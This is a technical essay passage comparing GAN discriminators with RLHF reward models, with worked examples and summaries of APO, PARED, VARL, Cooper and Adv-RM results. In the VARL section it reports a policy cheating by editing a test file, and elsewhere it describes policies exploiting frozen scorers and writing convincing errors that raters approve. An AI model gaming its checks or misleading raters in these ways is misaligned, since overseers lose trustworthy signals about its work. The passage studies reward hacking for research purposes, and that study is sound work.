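Ma and colleagues proved this for a finite set of responses, each of which could come from either source. An ordinary GAN discriminator learns the same thing, since its optimal output p/(p + q) is the logistic function of log(p/q).

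With preference labels, raters see the pair A and B with some frequency w, which depends on how often the policy writes each response. They choose A with probability P. A then wins with frequency wP and B with frequency w(1 − P), so w cancels and the best gap is log(P/(1 − P)). If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model with hidden scores s, this equals s(A) − s(B), and the optimal score is

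$$r^*_{\text{preference}}(y) = s(y) + \text{constant}$$

The policy's distribution q appears in the optimal score for source labels but not in the one for preference labels.

### Two responses, three policies

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that experts give answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%. Suppose also that raters comparing them prefer A 75% of the time. The table follows a policy that starts by favoring B, then matches the experts, and finally writes A more often than they do. Its starting point comes from Ma and colleagues.

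| Policy's share of A and B | A's lead with source labels | Best discriminator's accuracy | A's lead with preference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 2.77 | 80% | 1.10 |
| 80% and 20% | 0 | 50% | 1.10 |
| 95% and 5% | −1.56 | 57.5% | 1.10 |

Accuracy here is the probability that the discriminator picks the expert's response from a pair, where a pair of identical responses counts as a 50% chance.

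At first, both scorers score A higher than B. Once the policy matches the experts, the discriminator scores the two answers equally, while the reward model still scores A higher by the same margin. If the policy keeps shifting toward A, the discriminator starts to score B higher.

Raters would approve of that last step. Responses from the policy that writes A 95% of the time would beat the experts' responses about 54% of the time, again counting identical responses as coin flips. So source labels penalize a policy for becoming better than its reference data. The penalty can be large. If experts find an excellent proof once in 1,000 attempts and the policy has learned to write it once in ten, the proof's score is log(0.001/0.1), or about −4.6. A discriminator rewards such a response only until the policy writes it as often as the experts do.

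The example also shows why mode collapse and overoptimization are different problems. As B disappears from the policy's output, the source-label score for B rises without limit, so an ideal discriminator rewards the policy for writing B again. A GAN that loses B has failed at its objective. A policy trained on the preference score alone earns the most reward by always writing A, so it loses variety even if the reward model is perfect and nothing has been overoptimized. To keep B, developers need something besides the score, such as the KL penalty.

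### What chance accuracy means

In a GAN, a discriminator that performs at chance can be a sign of success, since no classifier can separate two identical distributions. A reward model that agrees with raters only half the time has usually learned nothing useful. (The exception is a set of pairs that raters themselves find equally good, on which even a perfect reward model would perform at chance.)

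In a GAN, a discriminator can perform at chance simply because it is weak, whether or not the generator is any good. Real GANs also rarely reach the ideal equilibrium. *Discriminator Rejection Sampling* points out that a constant output of 1/2 depends on very strict assumptions that fail in practice, and that GANs do not learn to reproduce their target distribution. In the GAD run that Ma and colleagues monitored, the discriminator's accuracy on the student's newest responses averaged 89%, so the student was still easy to tell from GPT-5-Chat. Training had nevertheless improved the student's answers, and anyone who expected accuracy to fall to 50% would have wrongly judged the run a failure.

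Accuracy on held-out data also matters less for a discriminator than for a reward model. *GAN Discriminators Don’t Generalize?*, a forum post, discusses a GAN whose discriminator had memorized its training images and had close to 50% accuracy on validation images. The researchers who trained it considered this consistent with its role, "which is not explicitly to generalize" but to give the generator a useful learning signal. A reward model with the same validation accuracy would be worthless, because its purpose is to score new responses that no rater has seen.

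### Why each scorer needs retraining

The policy still affects a reward model, because it determines which responses the raters compare. Suppose A's true lead over B is 1.10, whatever the policy, and developers draw 1,000 pairs of responses. If the policy writes A 20% of the time and B the rest, about 320 pairs contain both answers, and the estimate of A's lead has a standard error of about 0.13. If it writes A 95% of the time, only about 95 pairs contain both, and the standard error is about 0.24. If it writes B once in 1,000 responses, there will be about two useful comparisons, and the estimate will depend mostly on what the reward model learned from other responses.

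Developers therefore retrain the two scorers for different reasons. A reward model needs new labels when the policy starts producing responses that the reward model estimates inaccurately. A discriminator needs new samples because the correct answer has changed, so even one that was perfect when it was frozen will become wrong.

In the example, suppose we freeze the discriminator when the policy writes A 20% of the time. A's lead stays at 2.77, and a policy trained on that score passes the experts' 80% and ends up writing only A. Suppose there is also a third response that the experts write once in a million times and the old policy once in a billion. Its score is log 1,000, or about 6.9, compared with 1.39 for A. The frozen discriminator's scores are correct for the old policy, yet the highest one goes to a response that experts almost never write.

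This weakens the evidence from GAD's frozen discriminator, which the student exploited with very long answers. The failure looks like the overoptimization of a frozen reward model, but it has two possible causes that the experiment cannot separate. The discriminator may have misjudged responses unlike those in its training data, as a reward model might. Or its scores may have been correct with respect to the old student but no longer applied to the new one.

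In theory, a KL penalty removes the second cause. Let p be the experts' distribution, q_old the old policy and π the new one. If the penalty has a weight of 1 and measures distance from the old policy, the reward log(p/q_old) minus the penalty log(π/q_old) leaves log(p/π). Its average over the new policy's responses is highest when π equals p. GAD's penalty was too weak to protect much against this cause.

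Old data also affect the two scorers differently. Ma and colleagues show that keeping old student responses in the discriminator's training data shifts its target. In their version of the example, the current policy writes A 20% of the time and the older responses contain A half the time. When the two sources contribute equally, A's ideal lead falls from 2.77 to 2.01. Ma and colleagues treat this shift as a bias worth accepting only if the extra samples reduce random error by more. Old human comparisons introduce no such bias if raters would still make the same choices. Christiano and colleagues could train on every comparison they had collected without changing the reward model's target.

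### When preferences do not fit a single score

The reward model's independence from the policy assumes that one score per response can explain all the raters' choices. Suppose raters prefer A to B 75% of the time, B to C 75% of the time and A to C 75% of the time. Each result on its own implies a score gap of 1.10. But if A scores 1.10 above B and B scores 1.10 above C, then A scores 2.20 above C. Raters would then prefer A to C 90% of the time, not 75%, so no set of scores fits all three results.

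The best compromise depends on which pairs the raters compare. If they compare only A with B and B with C, the fitted score for B is 1.10 higher than for C. If they compare only A with B and A with C, B and C score the same. If all three pairs are equally common, A leads B, and B leads C, by about 0.76. Since the policy's responses determine the pairs, the policy can now influence the optimal score.

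A network too small to represent the raters' preferences has a similar problem, because training favors the most common comparisons. The contrast with source labels is therefore weaker in practice than in the derivation. Still, the policy's influence on a reward model comes from the model's poor fit to the preferences, while a discriminator depends on the policy even when it fits its labels perfectly.

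### Discriminators that keep information about the data

A defender of the analogy could object that the discriminator goes flat because of a fault in the usual GAN design. *Calibrating Energy-Based Generative Adversarial Networks* (Dai, Almahairi and colleagues, 2017) presents a GAN designed so that its discriminator does not go flat.

They first explain why an ordinary discriminator must score all samples equally if the generator is to keep matching the data. The generator's only training signal is the discriminator's score. If the generator matched the data but the discriminator still scored some samples above others, training would move the generator towards the higher-scoring samples and away from the match.

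Dai and colleagues therefore give the generator a second signal. Their discriminator assigns each sample a cost c(x), and the two networks train on

$$\max_c \min_{p_{\text{gen}}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{gen}}}[c(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[c(x)] + K(p_{\text{gen}})$$

Training pushes the discriminator to raise the cost of generated samples relative to real ones, and the generator to lower it. K is a convex function of the generator's distribution, and its form determines what the discriminator has learned by the end of training.

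| Choice of K | Discriminator's cost at the optimum | A's advantage over B in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Negative entropy | −log p_data(x), plus a constant | 1.39 |
| Half the sum of squared probabilities | −p_data(x), plus a constant | 0.6 |
| A constant, so no second signal | The same for everything that occurs in the data | 0 |

With negative entropy, the generator's loss is 1.39 lower for writing A than for writing B, but variety also lowers the loss. When the generator writes A 80% of the time, the extra benefit of writing the rarer B is also 1.39, so the two effects cancel.

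Adding K to an ordinary GAN isn't enough, because K contains nothing the discriminator can change. The optimal discriminator still depends only on the ratio of p_data to p_gen. When the generator matches the data, that ratio is 1 everywhere and the scores are flat. Dai and colleagues avoid this by replacing the classification loss with a difference in average cost, which lets the discriminator take many forms once the two distributions match. Finn and colleagues keep the classification loss, so their discriminator's output still goes flat, but the cost function inside it does not.

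Dai and colleagues tested their design on points drawn from three two-dimensional distributions: four equal clusters, two spirals, and a pair of clusters with 90% and 10% of the points. An ordinary GAN, a version with constant K and two entropy versions all generated excellent samples. The ordinary and constant-K discriminators were flat across the data, whereas both entropy versions learned where the points were dense. The two entropy versions estimated entropy differently, because it has no simple formula for these generators. On the unequal clusters, one of them wrongly scored the cluster with 10% of the points as the denser one.

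They also trained on images of the handwritten digit 1 and had the discriminators rank 1,000 images, half real and half generated. With the entropy term, the highest-ranked images all looked like the average 1, and the lowest-ranked were heavily slanted or had unusually thick or thin strokes. Without the term, the rankings showed no such clear pattern.

Source labels can therefore produce a stable score that does not go flat or depend on the policy, so the case against the analogy cannot rest on flatness alone. But the score, like Finn and colleagues' cost function, still reflects only how common a response is. A slanted 1 would get a lower score because fewer people write it, even though there is nothing wrong with it. In the two-response example, experts write A more often and raters also prefer it, so the entropy version and the reward model rank the two responses the same way. If experts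 wrote A just as often but raters preferred B 75% of the time, the entropy version would still favor A by 1.39, while the reward model would favor B by 1.10.

Developers can narrow the difference by choosing reference data that people already like. For instance, *Fake it till You Make it* (2025) describes a reward model trained to distinguish a few hundred human-preferred samples from a model's outputs. Human judgment then determines which reference samples are used, but the labels still record only where each sample came from.

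### The limits of human labels

Human preferences give a reward model a target outside the policy's control, but the target is less solid than the equations suggest.

Random mistakes do relatively little damage. If raters accidentally press the wrong button in 10% of comparisons, A's 75% share falls to 70% and its lead shrinks from 1.10 to 0.85. A stays ahead as long as the mistake rate is below 50%. If every pair were equally difficult and InstructGPT's labelers chose independently, their 73% agreement would mean that the more popular response won about 84% of the time, a lead of about 1.65. A perfect reward model would learn that lead, given enough comparisons. Some disagreement even helps, because if raters always chose A, the loss would keep increasing its lead without limit.

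Differences between raters matter more. Suppose one group prefers A 90% of the time and another prefers it only 30% of the time. If the first group provides 60% of the labels, A's overall share is 66% and it leads by 0.66 in reward. If the first group provides 20%, A's share is 42% and it trails by 0.32. A company can therefore reverse the ranking by hiring different raters or rewriting their instructions, without changing a single response. Old comparisons then introduce bias because they record choices made under a different standard. But the company's decisions cause this shift, whereas with a discriminator the policy's own training causes it.

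The size of a lead is also easy to misread, because it reflects how many raters prefer a summary rather than how much the difference matters. If 99% of raters prefer a summary without a spelling mistake, that summary leads the misspelled version by 4.6. If a factual correction is hard to notice and only 60% prefer the corrected version, the corrected version leads by 0.41. The reward model has accurately learned what people choose, but a policy trained on its scores gains over ten times as much from fixing the spelling as from fixing the fact.

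The hardest problem is a response that misleads raters. Suppose C is wrong but convincing, and raters prefer it to a correct answer 70% of the time. The optimal reward model then scores C 0.85 higher than the correct answer. Retraining on new comparisons does not help, because the same raters make the same mistake and the new data only makes the estimate of their preferences more precise. The policy has found responses that people prefer even though they are wrong, without changing anyone's preferences.

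The commenter who questioned Barak about GANs also raised this problem, comparing people who supervise advanced AI systems to non-experts overseeing senior software engineers who care only about looking good that day. The engineers would propose tests of one another's work and argue about what the tests showed. The commenter thought that society gets good results from experts by building trust over long periods, and that a layperson has no chance of settling a technical dispute between two of them. This argument is based on human institutions rather than experiments, and the commenter was still "fairly optimistic" that AI systems checking one another could extend supervision beyond human ability. But it does suggest one way Barak's shared drift could happen with preference labels. The policy learns to write convincing errors, the raters approve them, and each retrained reward model accurately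 reproduces that approval.

A discriminator offers some protection here that a reward model lacks. If experts never write C, the discriminator lowers C's score as soon as the policy starts to write it, however persuasive it is, because nobody has to judge the response. This protection depends on the demonstrations being correct, and the discriminator also lowers the score of a correct answer that the experts never thought of.

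## Reward models trained on real-versus-generated labels

If the difference that matters between reward models and discriminators is their labels, then changing only the labels should change what a scorer learns. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) tests this fairly directly. Its method, APO, trains one reward model on both human comparisons and real-versus-generated labels, and the paper also tries leaving out each kind.

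### Two kinds of label in one loss

APO updates the reward model as the policy changes, without collecting new human comparisons. For each prompt, it pairs a "golden" response, which serves as an example of a good answer, with a fresh response from the policy. The golden one always counts as the winner. The reward model then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}(\text{golden vs. policy}) + \beta_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}(\text{human comparisons})$$

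where both terms are the Bradley-Terry loss. The source-label term turns the reward model into a discriminator, since it lowers the score of whatever the policy currently writes relative to the golden answers. In APO's derivation, the human term begins as a constraint, which keeps the reward model's predicted preferences within a set KL divergence of people's real ones. Only part of that divergence depends on the reward model, and that part is the usual loss on human comparisons. The weight β₂ sets how strictly the constraint applies.

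APO found that β₂ had to be large. The paper explains that golden answers cost more to produce than comparisons, so the source-labeled set is normally smaller and the reward model can overfit to it. In its experiments, though, both sets came from the same 20,000 queries, so size may not be the whole reason.

The two optimal scores suggest that a large weight on the human term also keeps the source labels from outweighing the raters' choices. In the earlier example, where the policy writes answer A 95% of the time, source labels alone put A 1.56 below B. If every human comparison pairs A with B, a weight of 0.1 on the human term still leaves A 0.63 below. A weight of 0.3 brings the two level, and a weight of 5 puts A 0.97 ahead, close to the 1.10 that the raters' choices imply.

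The experiments used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, in which people chose between two responses to a query. GPT-4 wrote the golden responses, because human ones would have cost too much. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on held-out human choices. Calibration error is the gap between a reward model's predicted preference probabilities and how often people made each choice.

| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
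|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | 63.0% | 0.019 |
| Human comparisons, with training continued | 63.5% | 0.041 |
| Source-labeled pairs | 56.6% | 0.167 |
| Both (APO) | 66.7% | 0.033 |

Adversarial Preference Optimization reports that a reward model trained on source labels alone did only slightly better than guessing, and judges it too poor to train a policy. The reward model had learned to separate GPT-4's writing from that of a 7-billion-parameter model. None of the test responses came from GPT-4, which did not exist when Anthropic collected them, so much of what the reward model had learned did not help on the test.

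But adding source labels to human comparisons raised accuracy by almost 4 points, and further training on the comparisons alone did not. GPT-4's answers were usually better than the small model's, so people were somewhat more likely to prefer a response that resembled GPT-4's. That correlation should weaken as the policy approaches GPT-4's quality, but the experiments stopped well short of that point.

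The better reward model also produced better policies. APO tested three training methods on two base models, and a separate reward model scored the APO version higher in all six cases. One of the methods was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse responses without reinforcement learning. On the stronger base model, DPO with the ordinary reward model won 68.9% of comparisons with the starting model and lost 14.9%. With APO's reward model, it won 74.2% and again lost 14.9%. None of the three methods was an online policy-gradient method like PPO, which optimizes more strongly against the reward model.

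### Telling sources apart and ranking quality

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) drops the human comparisons. Its method, PARED, describes each response with eight numbers: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, the proportions of five automatically extracted topics, and the response's length. A logistic discriminator uses these numbers, their squares and their products to separate demonstrations from the policy's responses. The reward is log D, where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the response is a demonstration.

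GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, answering each prompt once for adults and once for children, and each audience had its own discriminator. Wiliński and colleagues first tested how well the discriminators could distinguish GPT-5.1's responses from those of GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen demonstration scores higher than a randomly chosen GPT-OSS-20B response, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On held-out prompts, AUC was 0.833 for adults and 0.910 for children.

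The same scores were much less useful for picking good responses. GPT-OSS-20B wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and a judge model compared the highest-scoring one with another chosen at random. Excluding ties, the highest-scoring response won 58.2% of the time overall, 62.7% for children and 54.1% for adults. The 95% confidence interval for adults was 48.8% to 59.3%, so the discriminator may have been no better than random choice for them.

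Suppose, for example, that demonstrations run to about 500 words and the policy's responses to about 300. Length alone then separates the two sources perfectly. But the 16 candidates all come from the policy and all have between 290 and 310 words, so length is almost no help in picking the best one. The discriminator has learned a feature that differs between the sources but varies little within either.

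A control experiment supports this explanation. GPT-5.1 answered prompts with and without the audience instructions, so the same model wrote both sets of responses. The AUC for the two audiences together fell from 0.875 to 0.676. Much of the original separation therefore probably reflected which model wrote the response rather than the behavior the instructions asked for. Wiliński and colleagues also observe that the 16 candidates often resembled one another, which left little to choose between. They did not vary how similar the candidates were, so the experiment cannot show how much each cause contributed.

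Putting source labels into the format of human comparisons doesn't help. Wiliński and colleagues note in an appendix that when the expert's response always beats the policy's, a flexible enough scorer still ranks responses by the log ratio from the previous section. DPO fits the same pairs but builds the score from the policy itself, as β log(π/π_ref), so it needs no separate scorer. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) repeats this kind of training in rounds, each time taking the rejected responses from the newest version of the model. Once that model's responses match the demonstrations, the pairs contain no further signal, even if both sets of responses could be better.

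### Training a policy on source labels

Wiliński and colleagues then used PARED's score as the reward for reinforcement learning, refitting the discriminators on the policy's recent responses during training. The table shows how often a judge model preferred each trained model to the original, excluding ties. Training started from either the original model or a version fine-tuned on the 4,000 demonstrations. The "average of two scores" method used no discriminator and rewarded the mean of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores.

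| Method | Qwen2.5-3B: from the original | Qwen2.5-3B: after fine-tuning | Gemma 3-4B: from the original | Gemma 3-4B: after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations only | 79.0% | – | 50.1% | – |
| DPO on source-labeled pairs | 46.9% | 82.0% | 47.1% | 54.2% |
| Average of two scores | 72.4% | 73.8% | 68.4% | 75.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% | 51.7% | 61.8% |

Fine-tuning followed by PARED gave the best Qwen result, so the demonstrations contained something useful that fine-tuning had not extracted. With only 500 demonstrations, adding PARED also raised the win rate from 57.9% with fine-tuning alone to 65.5%.

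These results are harder to attribute to source labels because two scores were averaged. Two of PARED's eight features are already quality judgments that a language model makes by reading the response. For Gemma, rewarding those judgments directly worked far better than learning from demonstrations how to combine them with the other features. For Qwen, the discriminator added nothing when training began from the original model, but it added a lot when training began from the fine-tuned model. A single judge model decided all the comparisons, and it may favor certain styles or lengths.

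Starting from the fine-tuned Qwen model, Wiliński and colleagues trained two policies on source-labeled rewards, one from a frozen discriminator and the other from a discriminator that they kept refitting.

| | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Average length at the start of training | 574 tokens | 553 tokens |
| Average length at the end | 1,480 tokens | 648 tokens |
| AUC near the end | 0.076 | 0.54 |
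| Wins against the original model | 58.1% | 85.8% |

The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens. An AUC of 0.076 means the policy's long responses outscored the demonstrations about 92% of the time, even though they resembled the demonstrations less than before. In a direct comparison, the policy with the refitted discriminator won 84.2% of the time.

GAD's frozen discriminator failed in a similar way, but that experiment could not show whether its scores were wrong or just out of date. PARED's discriminator is simple enough to inspect. Its weights on length and squared length were both positive, so unless other features counteracted them, the score kept rising with length, far beyond the lengths common in the demonstrations. This looks like bad extrapolation, the same fault that makes frozen reward models exploitable. Even a weak discriminator could cause the problem. The fine-tuned policy already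 resembled the demonstrations, and the AUC was only 0.52 at the start of the refitted run.

Refitting kept the AUC near chance, but the policy did not match the demonstrations. A broader measure of distance between the two sets of features rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236 during the refitted run. PARED's discriminator can detect only differences in the averages of the features, their squares and their products, so the two sets can still differ in other ways when the AUC is near 0.5. The judge still preferred the resulting policy, so closer imitation cannot explain all of its improvement.

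### Multiplying source labels by a verifier

For some tasks, a program can check whether a response is correct, for instance by running tests on code. Such a program is called a verifier. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combined a verifier with a discriminator in a method called VARL. The reward is

$$R(x, y) = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ passes the verifier}] \times D(\phi(y), x)$$

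The first factor is 1 for a response that passes and 0 for one that fails. D is the discriminator's probability that the response is a demonstration, and φ selects the discriminator's input. The discriminator trains alongside the policy, and its batches include only those policy responses that passed. It therefore doesn't have to learn to recognize failures, only to distinguish the policy's correct responses from the demonstrations.

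If the policy matched the demonstrations exactly, D would be 1/2 everywhere. Each correct response would earn 0.5 and each incorrect one would earn 0. The discriminator would no longer rank responses, but the verifier would still separate correct responses from incorrect ones, because its standard does not depend on the policy. The verifier provides the fixed target that human comparisons provide in an ordinary reward model.

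Damani and colleagues tested VARL on a bug-fixing task with 22,000 faulty Python programs, each paired with a human's fix. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. VARL raised the share of programs the policy fixed from 50% to 65%, with edits about as small as the human ones. Training on the verifier alone reached similar accuracy, but the policy often rewrote the whole program, despite instructions in the prompt not to.

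Damani and colleagues also trained a policy on the discriminator alone. The policy learned to make small edits, but its accuracy did not improve. Half of the original model's attempts failed the tests, so correctness could have helped the discriminator distinguish that model's code from the human fixes. The discriminator began as a copy of the same 7-billion-parameter model and received the problem statement, the faulty program and the proposed fix, so it could in principle have learned to check the code. Damani and colleagues conclude that the style of an edit, which is visible in every demonstration, is easier to learn than correctness, which demonstrations show only implicitly.

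In a story-writing task, the "verifier" was a language model that compared each story with a human's. VARL raised the policy's win rate against the human stories from 2% to 22%, according to a different judge. Training on the verifier alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones. Training on the discriminator alone kept the stories varied and close to the human distribution but barely improved their win rate.

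The third task had a deliberately flawed verifier. The policy had to combine a few numbers to reach a target, but it could pass by editing the test file instead of solving the problem. A policy trained on the verifier alone came to cheat in over 96% of its responses. With VARL, the cheating rate was 1%, and the share of problems the policy actually solved rose from 20% to 60%. During VARL training, cheating briefly became more common around step 30 and then almost disappeared. Damani and colleagues suggest that once the policy was cheating in many of its responses, the discriminator learned to treat cheating as a sign that the policy had written the response.

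This protection depends on the demonstrations. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote them, and 10% of them also contained cheating. If the policy cheated 1% of the time, cheating would be rarer in its output than in the demonstrations, so an ideal discriminator given only whether a response cheats would score cheating at 0.91 and honest work at 0.48. Training on those scores would push the cheating rate back up towards 10%. The real run showed no such rebound, possibly because the policy cheated too rarely for the reward to have much effect.

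The multiplication also lowers the reward for correct responses that experts rarely write. The policy writes the excellent proof from the earlier example 100 times as often as experts do, so an ideal discriminator would give it a D of about 0.01. Under VARL, the proof would then earn barely more reward than an incorrect one.

### Labels from rules and from disagreement

Source labels are only one way to train a reward model without new human judgments. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan et al., 2025) used a rule-based checker to create training pairs for mathematics problems. The checker extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a reference answer. On a benchmark of labeled responses, 96% of those it accepted were correct. But it often failed to read answers in unusual formats, so it accepted only 63% of the correct responses, and more than a quarter of those it rejected were correct.

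Cooper therefore relies on the checker mainly when it accepts a response. At each training step, Cooper takes a policy response that the checker accepted and has another language model rewrite it to reach a wrong answer. It then trains the reward model, which also receives the reference answer, to score the original above the altered version. The policy's original response is thus the preferred one in each pair, unlike in APO and PARED, where the demonstration is always preferred over the policy's response.

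| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B: average accuracy | Llama-3.2-1B: average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

Both policies got worse at mathematics when they trained against the frozen reward model. Hong and colleagues plot a collapse in which the reward jumped to almost its maximum around step 120 while test accuracy fell. Cooper avoided the collapse but beat the plain checker by only about half a point, so most of its benefit came from fixing a reward model that the policy could otherwise exploit.

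The benchmark accuracy of Cooper's reward model stayed near 89.7% throughout training instead of drifting towards chance as the policy improved, as one would expect if correctness rather than authorship determined the labels. Authorship also matched the labels, though, because the policy wrote every winning response and the assistant model edited every losing one. The reward model could therefore have learned to recognize the edits, but its steady benchmark accuracy suggests that it mostly did not.

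In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used disagreement between reward models as a label in their method, Adv-RM.

1. A separate policy, the adversary, trains to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and another reward model scores poorly. Its reward is R₁ − λR₂, with λ usually above 1, as long as R₁ exceeds the average score of ordinary responses to the same prompt.
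2. A filter keeps only the responses on which the two reward models disagree far more than they do on ordinary ones.
3. Each of these responses becomes the loser in a new training pair, and an ordinary response with an above-average score becomes the winner.
4. The developers add about 1,000 such pairs to the human comparisons and train a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer worked.

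Adversaries trained this way fooled three leading reward models, one of them with 340 billion parameters, in over 80% of attempts. The reward models gave high scores to responses that had no punctuation or had random text in the middle. With the retrained reward models, a policy could train for three times as many steps before it began to exploit the score.

Disagreement between reward models works as a label only in extreme cases. Bukharin and colleagues measured how it correlates with response quality, as scored by a large reward model. The correlation was −0.05 for ordinary responses, which is almost no relationship, and −0.70 for the adversary's responses, where strong disagreement usually indicated a bad response. If two reward models share a blind spot, they would not disagree about it, and the method would miss the problem.

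Adv-RM adds training pairs that always label an ordinary response as better than one from the adversary. These pairs resemble source labels, but the adversary was trained to write responses that one of the reward models scores low, so the fact that it wrote a response is good evidence that the response is bad. The policy that developers want to improve is separate from the adversary, and its responses aren't labeled worse merely because it wrote them. Adv-RM also keeps all the original human comparisons, as APO does.

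### Limiting what the scorer sees

A discriminator can use any difference between two sources, including ones that nobody cares about. One remedy is to remove the unwanted differences from its input. In VARL's story-writing task, Damani and colleagues compared a discriminator given whole stories with one given short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone. The discriminator given whole stories relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short during training. With the descriptions, training was steadier and the policy earned more reward from the judge.

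PARED provides a cleaner test because Wiliński and colleagues removed length and kept the other seven features. With length included, policies that started from the fine-tuned Qwen model won 58.1% of comparisons when trained with a frozen discriminator and 85.8% when trained with a continually refitted one. Without length, they won 83.7% and 84.6%. For policies trained with a frozen discriminator, removing length therefore raised the win rate almost as much as continual refitting did.

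However, developers have to know which feature to hide, and the policy cannot learn anything from the discriminator that the remaining features don't capture. If the demonstrations are factually careful but no feature measures accuracy, PARED's reward does not account for it. Restricting the features can also shift the weakness to the ones that remain. PARED's helpfulness score comes from a fixed language model, and the policy could learn to exploit that model's errors. Refitting the discriminator might then reduce the weight on helpfulness, but the reward would also respond less to real improvements in helpfulness.

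The remedy works less well for reward models trained on human comparisons. Any feature that reveals the author makes a scorer more accurate on source labels, whereas a feature helps with human labels only if it predicts what people choose, which rules out many irrelevant differences. Length often does predict those choices, and Bukharin and colleagues cite an earlier reward-model design that separates it from the rest of the score. But people sometimes prefer a longer answer because it contains more useful detail, and a reward model with no access to length would lose some of that information.

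Hiding features would also not fix the failures that Adv-RM found. A reward model that gives a high score to a response with random text in the middle has that text in its input but fails to penalize it. It needs training examples in which such responses are ranked lower, and hiding features could make the fault harder to correct.

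## Starting from a pretrained model under a KL penalty

The outcome of training depends partly on where the trained model starts and how far it may move. A GAN's generator starts from random weights, and nothing in its loss ties it to them. A language model trained against a reward model can already write fluent text when that training starts, and the KL penalty discourages it from moving away from that starting point.

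### How a GAN's generator loses its gradient

Goodfellow and colleagues had noticed that a confident discriminator leaves the generator with almost no gradient. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) traced the problem to geometry.

A generator might turn 100 random numbers into an image with 12,288 color values. Its input can vary in only 100 independent directions, so its images form at most a 100-dimensional surface in a 12,288-dimensional space, however much the network bends it. There is strong evidence that real images also lie on a low-dimensional surface. Two such surfaces almost never coincide over any stretch, just as two curves on a sheet of paper may cross at a few points but share a path only if someone has lined them up exactly.

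A discriminator can therefore separate real images from generated ones perfectly, except where the two sets intersect, which has zero probability. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that one such discriminator outputs 1 at and near the real images and 0 at and near the generated ones. Slightly changing a pixel doesn't change the discriminator's output, so backpropagation passes a gradient of zero to the generator.

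A trained discriminator only approximates the perfect one. If its output and slope together stay within ε of the perfect discriminator's, the gradient of the generator's original loss is smaller than Mε/(1 − ε), where M measures how strongly the images respond to the generator's weights. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers this limit from about 0.11M to 0.01M, so the generator learns less from a better discriminator. The Jensen-Shannon divergence gives the generator no direction in which to move, because it equals log 2 for any two surfaces of this kind, whether far apart or nearly touching.

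Arjovsky and Bottou trained an image GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, then froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator's error fell quickly towards zero, and its accuracy sometimes reached 100% in fewer than 50 steps. This happened even after 25 passes, when the images looked very good. Starting the generator from random weights makes the problem worse, but improving the generator doesn't remove it. Goodfellow and colleagues' alternative loss, which trains the generator to maximize log D, gives larger gradients but makes the updates very unstable.

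*A Brief Introduction to Generative Models* (2021) describes Arjovsky and Bottou's remedy, which is to add random noise to both the real and the generated images. This spreads the two distributions until they overlap. Engineers can reduce the noise as training proceeds.

### Why a pretrained policy overlaps more with its reference data

A language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, however small. The policy could therefore have written any of the demonstrations, and the geometric argument doesn't apply. There is also no need to add noise to create overlap, because the policy already samples its tokens at random.

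In practice, though, the overlap can be too small to matter. A language model with random weights picks tokens almost uniformly. With a vocabulary of 50,000, its chance of producing a particular sequence of five tokens is about 1 in 3 × 10²³. Every response it sampled would be gibberish, so there would be no good ones to reinforce, whatever scorer was used. Pretraining solves this problem, and fine-tuning on demonstrations brings the policy even closer to them. When Wiliński and colleagues started from a policy fine-tuned this way, their PARED discriminator could at first barely distinguish the policy's responses from the demonstrations.

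But that discriminator used only eight features. Small differences between two language models add up over a long response. If the policy's choice of each token diverges from the experts' by an average of 0.05 nats, a 400-token response has a total KL divergence of 20 nats. A typical response from the policy is then e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, times as likely under the policy as under the experts. An ideal discriminator would almost never make a mistake, even though the two models write very similar text.

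A text discriminator and the policy therefore still need to be kept balanced, like the two networks in a GAN, as GAD's warm-up experiments showed. If the discriminator identifies the policy by a feature common to all the policy's responses, its scores give little indication of which response to reinforce.

A reward model trained on preference labels cannot become too accurate in this way. The better it predicts human choices, the better it ranks the policy's own responses, and the policy can keep learning as long as those responses differ in quality. Developers therefore have no reason to limit the reward model's accuracy to help the policy learn. They do need to keep the policy from shifting toward responses that the reward model scores wrongly, and they use the KL penalty for this.

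### The best policy for a fixed reward

For a single prompt, the policy in the standard pipeline maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

If the reward r is fixed, this problem has an exact solution. Define a candidate policy

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r in the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

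$$\beta \log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence in the second term is zero, which happens only when π equals π\*. Under the best policy, each response's probability is therefore its starting probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

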